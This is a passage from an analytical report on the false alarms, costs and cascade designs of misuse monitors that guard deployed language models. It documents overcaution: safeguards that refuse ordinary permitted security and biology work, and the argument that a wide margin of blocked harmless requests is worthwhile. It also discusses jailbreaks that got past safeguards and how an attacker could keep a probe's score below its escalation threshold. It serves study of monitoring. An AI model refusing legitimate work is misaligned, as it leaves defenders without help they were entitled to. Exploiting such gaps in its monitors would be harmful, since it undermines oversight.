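Even if all 62 had been attacks, that would be about one for every two million exchanges. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand alarms from the monitor in the table would be real. But the users were contractors doing paid work, mostly in short conversations, and the public may behave differently. The count also leaves out anything Sonnet 5 missed. In addition, 95% of the flagged transcripts came from people whose job was to test the model, and a monitor that reads only the conversation has little chance of distinguishing these testers from real attackers.

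OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for ordinary users, though for mental health rather than misuse. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. The base rate of misuse per user can likewise be several times the rate per message. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate considerably, and it uses the same medical comparison as Axelsson to explain why its detection has false positives.

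Counts of banned accounts are much larger. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), a page of enforcement statistics, reports 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million for the second half, and the July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The latest increase, roughly eightfold, does not necessarily mean that misuse rose as much, because both 2026 editions list breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions as grounds for enforcement, alongside breaches of the usage policy. None of these breaches is necessarily a jailbreak. The page also omits the total number of accounts and exchanges needed to calculate a rate, and one banned account could have produced a single bad exchange or thousands.

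Threat reports describe individual attackers in more detail. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) covers cases of Claude misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much the model increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These cases show that serious attackers exist, but they can't be used to estimate how common such attackers are, because the report includes only people whom Anthropic caught and chose to write about.

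One might hope to work the base rate out from the alarms. Rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

When attacks are rare, however, the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. In the bottom row of the table, the flag rate is 0.0509% and the FPR is 0.05%. An operator who slightly underestimated the FPR, at 0.045%, would estimate a base rate of about 6.6 in 100,000 instead of 1. Having people review the alarms is more reliable, but dividing the confirmed attacks by all exchanges gives only a minimum base rate, because it leaves out attacks that raised no alarm.

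### Different users, domains and months

A service's overall base rate is an average over groups with very different attack rates. Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, and that new accounts with suspicious payment details produce 1% of the exchanges but half the attacks. The base rate is then 1 in 200 for these accounts and about 1 in 20,000 for the rest. With the monitor from the table, an alarm has a 90% chance of being real for the suspicious accounts and an 8% chance for the rest.

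This is a good reason to use information about the account as well as the conversation. Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 so that they block fewer legitimate requests. In the odds formula, these signals change the prior odds. They can help only if attackers find it hard to acquire trusted accounts.

Attempts to get help with a biological weapon will be more common among biology questions than among recipes, which raises precision. But biology also contains more hard negatives, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and these raise the FPR. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard negatives. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if the rest were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Estimating precision in a domain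 therefore requires a base rate and an FPR that were both measured in that domain.

The attack rate also changes over time. Alfano and colleagues describe how models uncovered critical vulnerabilities in widely used software in October 2026, leading to a general increase in cyberattacks and the name "Black October". Nobody has published the effect on the share of chatbot exchanges that are attacks, but a campaign against a service could easily raise it tenfold. For the monitor in the table, a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would raise precision from 1.8% to 15%. The flag rate would rise only from 0.051% to 0.059%, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms might not notice the campaign.

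### How many harmless exchanges a test needs

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor needs an FPR of about that size for half its alarms to be real. Showing that it has one takes a very large test. If the true FPR is $f$, the chance of seeing no alarm in $n$ independent harmless exchanges is $(1-f)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the FPR is below $f$, we need this chance to be at most 5%:

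$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate (FPR) is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 harmless exchanges without an alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000. For an FPR of 0.05%, about 6,000 exchanges without an alarm are enough.

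Academic tests are usually much smaller. Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on 200 curated prompts or about 1,000 from real users, and measured false alarms on sets of 500 real-user prompts. They were studying FPRs of 1% and 5%, but even zero false alarms on 1,000 prompts would show only that the FPR is below 0.3%. One of the detectors in Abbasi and colleagues' study raised no alarms on 825 harmless sessions, so they report only that its FPR is at most 0.4%. With a TPR of 76%, the detector could have a precision as low as 2% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

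The exchanges also have to be independent and resemble the service's real traffic. A thousand variations on one template provide much less evidence than a thousand separate requests. Using real traffic solves this problem, but real traffic contains attacks (about 30 in 300,000 exchanges at a base rate of 1 in 10,000), so someone has to check whether each alarm is false.

A large service can put an upper limit on its FPR without checking any alarms, by counting them all as false. If the monitor flags 500 of a million exchanges, the FPR in that period can't have been much above 0.05%. A company with millions of users can therefore get a tight limit within a day, but outside researchers with a few thousand prompts cannot. This method doesn't work for the TPR, because missed attacks raise no alarm for anyone to check.

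### When the response to an alarm is cheap

Axelsson's argument assumes that a person has to deal with each alarm. If the response is automatic and mild, low precision may not matter. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a real alarm and $C$ the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when

$$\text{precision}\times B > (1-\text{precision})\times C,$$

that is, when $B/C$ exceeds the number of false alarms per real one. In the bottom row of the table, there are about 56 false alarms per real one. Delaying 56 harmless answers by a second to stop one person from getting help with a nerve agent would be an easy choice.

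The objection is strongest when an alarm only triggers another automated check. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed all of them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Almost every alarm from the first scan was false, but that hardly mattered because no person had to read them. Precision mattered at the second stage instead, which had to clear millions of harmless transcripts without passing on more than staff could handle.

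Sending a user to a weaker model also seems to do little harm, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic accepted many false alarms for this reason, and it describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block for greater assurance. It went further with biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this decision by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Such severe potential harm corresponds to a very large $B$ in the inequality above.

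But the fallbacks caused enough trouble that Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Even after the update, Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A fallback that is a minor nuisance to someone asking about a lab result can make the product useless to a virologist, who triggers it all day. The total harm therefore depends on how many false alarms there are and who receives them, and precision alone doesn't measure either. Low precision is clearly unacceptable when the response is severe. If a service with the middle row's 15% precision banned an account at every alarm, it would ban five or six innocent users for each attacker.

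## What does a false positive cost in a service used by millions?

A monitor that flags 0.05% of exchanges would raise 500,000 alarms a day on a service that handles a billion exchanges daily, and nearly all of them would be false if attacks are rare. ChatGPT users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, so the same monitor would raise about 1.25 million alarms a day there. OpenAI released that message count in July 2025, and the service has probably grown since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people were using it by August 2026.

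Spread evenly, these alarms would bother few people. Even if each one hit a different user, fewer than one user in a hundred would get one in any given week. Long sessions are another matter. A coding agent can get through 100 exchanges in one job, and with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm at each exchange, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{100}\approx 4.9\%,$$

if the alarms are independent. A monitor that interrupts one exchange in 2,000 can therefore interrupt one long job in 20. For the same reason, the figure Anthropic gave for Fable 5 (alarms in less than 5% of sessions) isn't directly comparable with a rate per exchange.

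### Choosing a response

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what the service does next. The comparison of benefit and cost in the previous section also gives a threshold for a single exchange. Let $p$ be the probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything the operator knows about it. Write $C_{FN}$ for the harm that a response would prevent (the earlier $B$) and $C_{FP}$ for its cost to a harmless user (the earlier $C$). The operator should then respond when

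$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

The table applies this rule to six responses, using invented costs. One needless refusal costs 1 unit, and stopping an attack is worth 10,000 units.

| Response | What a mistake costs | Invented cost | Worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Storage and some privacy | – | – |
| Run a second automated check | Computing, perhaps a short delay | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million |
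| Switch to a weaker model | A worse answer | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Refuse | No answer | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Send to human review | Staff time, and a stranger reads the conversation | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Suspend the account | Loss of all access, at least until an appeal | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

Logging has no threshold here because a log prevents nothing until someone acts on it, but it can still be useful later. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It says it does this because the data help it find attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives. Every customer gives up some privacy as a result, including those who never set off an alarm.

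Each threshold marks the level of suspicion at which a given response is better than doing nothing. If two responses prevent the same harm, the one that does less harm to wrongly flagged users is always better, so suspending an account makes sense only because it also stops the attacker's next attempt. A second automated check takes so little compute that it is worth running on very weak suspicion, which is the reasoning behind cascades.

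A probe's score must be adjusted for how rare attacks are before it can be used as $p$. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives an exchange a score of 0.99, and that this score is accurate for the training mix. The odds of harm in that mix are 99 to 1. On a service where one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, they are 99 to 99,999, or about 1 in 1,000. With the invented costs, that is high enough to justify a refusal but far too low to justify a suspension.

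Human review scales worst. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, 500,000 alarms take about 16,700 hours, or a day's work for about 2,100 people. Companies that monitor their own networks have had a smaller version of this problem for years. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports on a survey and interviews with practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that check alarms from a company's security tools. The practitioners said that false alarms were very common and had to be checked by hand. They attributed most of them to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the behaviour was legitimate in that organisation.

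Chat monitors also flag harmless requests. When a penetration tester (someone a company pays to attack its own systems) asks for a working exploit, a monitor that detects exploit requests classifies the content correctly. But neither the monitor nor a human reviewer has access to the contract that shows the request is harmless.

### How Google weighs its errors

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for hard negatives. At first glance, they seem to consider a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as bad as a missed attack.

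But the weights multiply rates, and the two rates apply to very different numbers of exchanges. With a base rate of $\pi$, the expected cost per exchange is

$$\pi\,C_{FN}\,\text{FNR} + (1-\pi)\,C_{FP}\,\text{FPR},$$

where FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of attacks that the monitor misses. Setting the two coefficients in the ratio 5 to 50 gives

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{5}{50}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

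At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the weights make one missed attack as bad as roughly 10,000 false alarms, so under the cost rule the operator should act on anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same weights make a miss only as bad as 100 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues don't give a base rate, so this ratio depends on the one we assume.

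They originally gave misses a weight of 1, which at 1 in 100,000 values a miss at 2,000 false alarms. They found the resulting miss rates extremely high and raised the weight to 5. The results for the probe design they selected show what the change bought:

| | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 2.01% | 6.71% |
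| Missed attacks, short prompts | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 39.38% | 26.25% |

In a billion exchanges that include 10,000 attacks, all short prompts, the higher weight would catch about 810 more attacks and raise about 4.9 million more false alarms, or roughly 6,000 for each extra attack caught. It is therefore worth using only if missing an attack is worse than raising about 6,000 false alarms.

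Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on hard negatives a weight of only 2 and say that occasional ones are acceptable. But hard negatives are a small part of traffic. If they make up 1% of harmless exchanges, this weight counts each false alarm on them about four times as much as an ordinary one. The weight did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained no hard negatives. It mattered only when the researchers scored the finished monitors.

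### Who gets the false alarms

The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, which in this test were all coding requests, and nearly ten times as many harmless security questions. Text classifiers had the same problem:

| Monitor | Ordinary prompts | Harmless security questions | Harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% |
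| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% |

The security questions included requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked and to review code for vulnerabilities. Experts picked them because they resemble attacks, so the false positive rate for security work in general is probably lower. The percentages are also consistent with test sets of only 149 questions and 61 conversations, so the monitors' results differ by only a handful of examples.

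Even so, some users get far more false alarms than others. Someone who asks 20 ordinary questions a day would get at least one false alarm on about 13% of days, if the alarms are independent. Someone who asks 20 security questions of this kind would get one on about 75% of days. If such questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, they trigger about 9% of the false alarms. An average over all users hides this difference, and the users most affected are often people who defend computer systems against the attacks the monitor is meant to prevent.

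### Claude Fable 5

The fullest public record of the harm false positives do comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. When its classifiers flag a request, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) takes over and the user is notified. This fallback lowers $C_{FP}$ in the cost rule, which justifies a lower threshold. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic head of product, told Fortune (2026) that the company recognised some benign requests would be blocked at first and was working on improvements.

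Three days later the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

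Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned with it on July 1. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Outside tests suggest the effect was large, at least on some tasks. According to the personal blog Rentier Digital, the benchmark project BridgeMind reran its coding tests the day after the model returned, and the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of the 12 debugging tasks had fallen back to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored each of those as zero. A real user would have got an answer from Opus, so the score exaggerates the loss, and 12 tasks is a very small sample. But the problem already existed in June, when *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

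Anthropic argues that blocking some harmless requests limits what a jailbreak can reach. Many jailbreaks are narrow and shift the boundary of what the model will do only slightly. A slight shift exposes dangerous requests if the boundary sits right next to them, but if the classifier also blocks a wide band of probably harmless requests, the same jailbreak only gets the attacker into that band. Anthropic made this band, called the safety margin, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. On this view, resisting attackers who adapt requires some false positives, and a test on a fixed set of attacks will underestimate their value.

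Some requests are also inherently ambiguous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this overlap between legitimate and dangerous work by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The legitimate requests are benign triggers, and reading the text more accurately won't eliminate all of them.

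The July classifier is harder to defend on these grounds. $C_{FN}$ covers only the harm that a block prevents, and blocking Fable 5 prevents little if a weaker model will give the same help. The new classifier did widen the margin, and it probably helped get the model back to its users, which is a benefit the formula leaves out.

Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems and hasn't published whether any of them is a probe. The Fable 5 record is good evidence of how false positives harm users, but we therefore can't use it to determine how often probes produce them.

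### Defenders locked out

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company set out to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with AI agents. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The company then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

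*The safety penalty*, an August post from Cisco's security research group, Talos, builds a broader complaint around this case. Its complaint is that every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, which takes time that is precious during a live attack. Attackers avoid this delay because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep available a model whose safeguards they control.

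Talos says that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was, but reports that its agents did in hours what would usually take days. It also found the switch useful because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems. It recommends having such a model ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

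The point about attackers matters most for the cost rule, because blocking an attacker does little if he can get the same help elsewhere. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Both could be right about different tasks. Blocking a request to build a chain of exploits may well deny attackers help they can't get elsewhere, but blocking log analysis or fixing a simple bug probably doesn't, since open-weight models already do both.

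One developer had a similar experience in November. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), he describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for easy security improvements in a product he works on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work, and he finished the job with GLM 5.3, another open-weight model. This is a single angry account, and he doesn't say which Claude model he was using or what kind of safeguard stopped it. Hugging Face doesn't identify the type of monitor in its case either. But in both cases, the false positive led a defender to switch to a model that the provider doesn't monitor.

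### Verified access

When the missing evidence is about the user, the provider can ask for it. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work sets off its safeguards. Cornelißen (2026) describes the terms in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*. Individuals on a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, with an official photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations can also apply for higher tiers, such as one for red teams. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for the red-team tier. Its Life Sciences Verification Program similarly offers biologists more permissive safeguards for biology.

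Like account trust signals, verification lowers the prior odds of an attack but makes trusted accounts worth stealing. Anthropic therefore requires members of the cyber programme to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. It will tighten both rules on December 15, 2026.

The programme shifts some of the burden of false positives onto the people who apply. The ./techtipsy developer objected to handing over his ID and waiting several business days when he might still be rejected. Members must also let Anthropic retain their traffic, which Cornelißen considers especially delicate when it describes unfixed flaws in a company's own product. Free users can't join. A company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday can't wait two days for approval, so the programme helps in an emergency only if the company has already enrolled.

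Anthropic says that ordinary security work, such as reviewing code, fixing known problems and assessing alerts, should not need verification. This is a claim about the classifier's false-positive rate on such work, and Anthropic hasn't published that rate. Under its usage policy, a block does not in itself mean the user broke the rules, so a mistaken block does not automatically become a mistaken suspension.

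## How do deployed systems combine probes with stronger classifiers?

Deployed systems use a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. At Anthropic, the first monitor is a probe and the second is a language model trained as a text classifier.

### Why the first stage can afford false alarms

When the first stage escalates an exchange instead of refusing it, a false alarm costs the user nothing unless the second stage also objects. Let $\text{TPR}_1$ and $\text{FPR}_1$ be the shares of attacks and harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. Let $\text{TPR}_2$ and $\text{FPR}_2$ be the shares of those escalated exchanges that the second stage then flags. For the whole cascade,

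$$\text{TPR} = \text{TPR}_1\times\text{TPR}_2, \qquad \text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_1\times\text{FPR}_2.$$

A probe with a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% would be intolerable on its own, since it would refuse one harmless request in 20. But if the second stage clears 99% of the harmless exchanges it receives, the cascade's FPR is only 0.05%.

Classification is harder in the second stage than it would be on ordinary traffic, because the harmless exchanges that reach it are the ones that look most like attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade of two text classifiers before they tried probes. The first escalated about 10% of traffic, and the second, used alone, would have flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. If the two made independent errors, the cascade would refuse about 0.01% of traffic. It refused 0.036%, although some of the gap may come from differences between WildChat and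 Anthropic's own traffic.

The cost is also simple to work out. Every exchange incurs the first-stage cost $c_1$, and a share $e$ of them also incurs the second-stage cost $c_2$, so the average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

The share $e$ is the first stage's flag rate. When attacks are rare, $e$ is close to the first stage's false-positive rate, $\text{FPR}_1$, so that rate mainly determines how much compute the system uses.

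In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second, $c_2$. With 10% of traffic escalated, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times $c_2$. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report. Escalating less traffic could therefore save at most 0.10 times $c_2$. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes almost all of the first stage's compute. If the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to about 0.055 times $c_2$, an eighth of the previous figure.

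### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published this design in January 2026 under the name Constitutional Classifiers++. A linear probe reads the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout every exchange. When its score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier that Anthropic trained from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the prompt and the response together. The system then combines the two logits:

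$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

After escalation, the system scores an exchange by adding 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the stronger classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares escalation to passing a case to a manager, but the probe keeps slightly more weight than the classifier it escalates to. Suppose the threshold for refusal is 0 and the classifier gives an exchange a logit of −3, meaning that it looks harmless. If the probe's logit is +1, the final score is −0.80 and the user gets the answer. If it is +4, the final score is +0.85 and the system refuses.

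Cunningham, Wei and colleagues still include the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On their recorded jailbreaks, the two together missed far fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers tuned the weights for this comparison on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

They then ran the system on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

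The cascade saved less compute in production than a similar one did in an earlier test on recorded exchanges. In that test, the cascade beat the text classifier with a hundredth of its compute. In production, the cascade escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so it used about 18 times less compute than running the same classifier on everything.

### One million exchanges

The table shows a million exchanges passing through this system. The totals use the published rates, but the base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the number of attacks that survive each stage are invented.

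| | All traffic | Escalated by the probe | Flagged by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Harmless exchanges | 999,900 | 54,905 | 410 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 55,000 | 500 |
| Share that are attacks | 0.01% | 0.17% | 18% |

Only about one in 580 of the probe's alarms is real, so an alarm alone is very weak evidence of an attack. But attacks are 17 times more common among the flagged exchanges than in overall traffic, and the second stage has to examine only 55,000 exchanges instead of a million. The second stage clears more than 99% of the harmless exchanges it examines, and those users never learn that they were flagged.

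Ten attacks get through, five at each stage. A better text classifier could catch only the five that reached the second stage.

### What the probe improved

Anthropic's summary says that the refusal rate fell by 87% from the original system. This compares the new 0.05% with the 0.38% in Anthropic's 2025 paper on the first Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design, and its refusal rate was much lower:

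| System | Compute (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The system with a probe refused exchanges about a third less often than this version of the older design, but more than a third more often than the cascade without a probe (500 per million exchanges, up from 360). Even these comparisons are rough, because each rate comes from a system's first week on production traffic, the systems guarded different Claude models, and any operator can lower a refusal rate by raising the threshold. The figures therefore don't show whether adding a probe leads to more false alarms or fewer.

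The reduction in compute is much clearer. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the text-only cascade. Red-teamers also found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt, though the counts were small.

These differences are less dramatic relative to the cost of the whole service. Anthropic says the original classifiers added 23.7% to its computing costs. If the older design in the table cost the same, the text-only cascade would add about 6.6% and the final system about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The probe would therefore save nearly 6% of the cost of running the model. That is a lot of money for a large service, but a company could have afforded the text-only cascade.

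The text-only cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, so that saving didn't come entirely from cascading either.

### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe can also block a request by itself. It has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and the verdict depends on where the probe's score $s$ falls:

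$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

When the probe's score falls in the middle band, the system uses only the language model's classification, for instance from Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction, and does not average it with the probe's.

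To choose the thresholds, they start by sending everything to the language model and then ask which exchanges the probe could take over at the lowest cost in errors. Sort the exchanges by probe score, from lowest to highest. For exchange $i$, let $\ell_-^{(i)}$ be the penalty if the probe calls it harmless and $\ell_{\text{LM}}^{(i)}$ the penalty for the language model's verdict. Letting the probe clear the $k$ lowest-scoring exchanges changes the total penalty by

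$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_-^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{LM}}^{(i)}\right).$$

A similar sum gives the change from letting the probe block the highest-scoring exchanges. The two ends of the score range don't affect each other, so the method can keep extending whichever end adds less error per language-model call avoided.

A cascade can also be more accurate than its second stage alone. Suppose the 1,000 exchanges with the lowest probe scores are all harmless, but the language model would wrongly flag two of them. Letting the probe clear all 1,000 avoids 1,000 calls to the language model and two false alarms.

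Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds using a weighted error measure, on which their selected probe scored 2.64% and the language model Flash scored 2.04%. A cascade that deferred 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly 2% of its cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so deferring 8% of prompts should cost about 8% as much as running Flash on all of them, if all prompts cost the same. A cost of 2% would mean deferring about 2% of prompts, so the two results probably come from different thresholds, unless the deferred prompts were unusually short.

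The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into how the settings rank. They also drew their cost curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which they consider harmless because they varied only one parameter. The results are good evidence that a cascade can roughly match Flash at a small fraction of its cost, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

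The 8% was also measured on test sets, which contain far more attacks and hard negatives than ordinary traffic, so the share on a live service could be quite different. The upper threshold, $\tau_2$, needs particular care there, because if 0.1% of harmless exchanges scored above it, the probe would wrongly block about 1,000 exchanges per million, twice as many as Anthropic's full system flags, without passing them to the language model.

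Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Google's Gemini. It is unclear from this statement whether a language model reviews the uncertain cases in that deployment, and the error rates they report come from test sets. The probes they tested read only the user's input, so they would miss a harmless-looking request that produced a harmful answer.

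### Attacks that the first stage passes

A cascade that relies on escalation can't catch a larger share of attacks than its first stage escalates, because $\text{TPR}_2$ can't exceed 1. In Google's tests, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. Flash can catch the attacks the probe missed only if the probe scores them above $\tau_1$, so an attacker can avoid the stronger classifier by keeping the probe's score below that threshold.

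These misses are also hard to find. In the worked example, only five of the 945,000 passed exchanges are attacks, so if the operator sent a random sample of 10,000 to the second stage, the sample would have about a 5% chance of containing an attack.

Lowering the escalation threshold is a more practical remedy, and a probe keeps the added cost low. By the estimates above, each additional percentage point of escalated traffic adds about 0.15% to the cost of Anthropic's service, so doubling the escalated share to 11% would add about 0.8%. The second stage would also receive more harmless exchanges and wrongly flag some of them, so its own threshold might have to rise.

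Another remedy is to give the first stage an easier task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a cascade for cybersecurity in which a probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as "cyber related". A language model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

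Cunningham, Wei and colleagues aimed their first stage at jailbreak attempts and contrasted it with OpenAI's, a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology. The Fable 5.1 probe is closer to OpenAI's approach. An attacker has to hide the subject of the request to get past it, which is probably harder than hiding a bad intention. But requests from every penetration tester and every developer fixing a security bug also go to the second stage, which has to separate legitimate work from attacks almost by itself.

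Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the model performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. The classifiers blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's. These block rates reflect the combined verdict of both stages, so they don't measure how many false alarms the probe causes. The newer Fable 5.2 also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

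Another layer can examine exchanges that the probe let through. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The system appends a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens.

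At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of those that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful. Among the high-priority conversations, it caught 94%. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, so an attack that both missed would not lower them. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

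A 1% false positive rate is far too high for automatic refusals, but reviewers can use the priority scores to decide where to start. The assessment also comes after the response, too late to withhold a harmful answer.

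## Do a probe's measured error rates hold on real traffic?

A developer sets a probe's threshold on a collection of harmless prompts, then runs the probe on the service's own traffic. If the probe scores harmless traffic differently from those prompts, its false-positive rate (FPR) changes, even if nobody is trying to defeat it.

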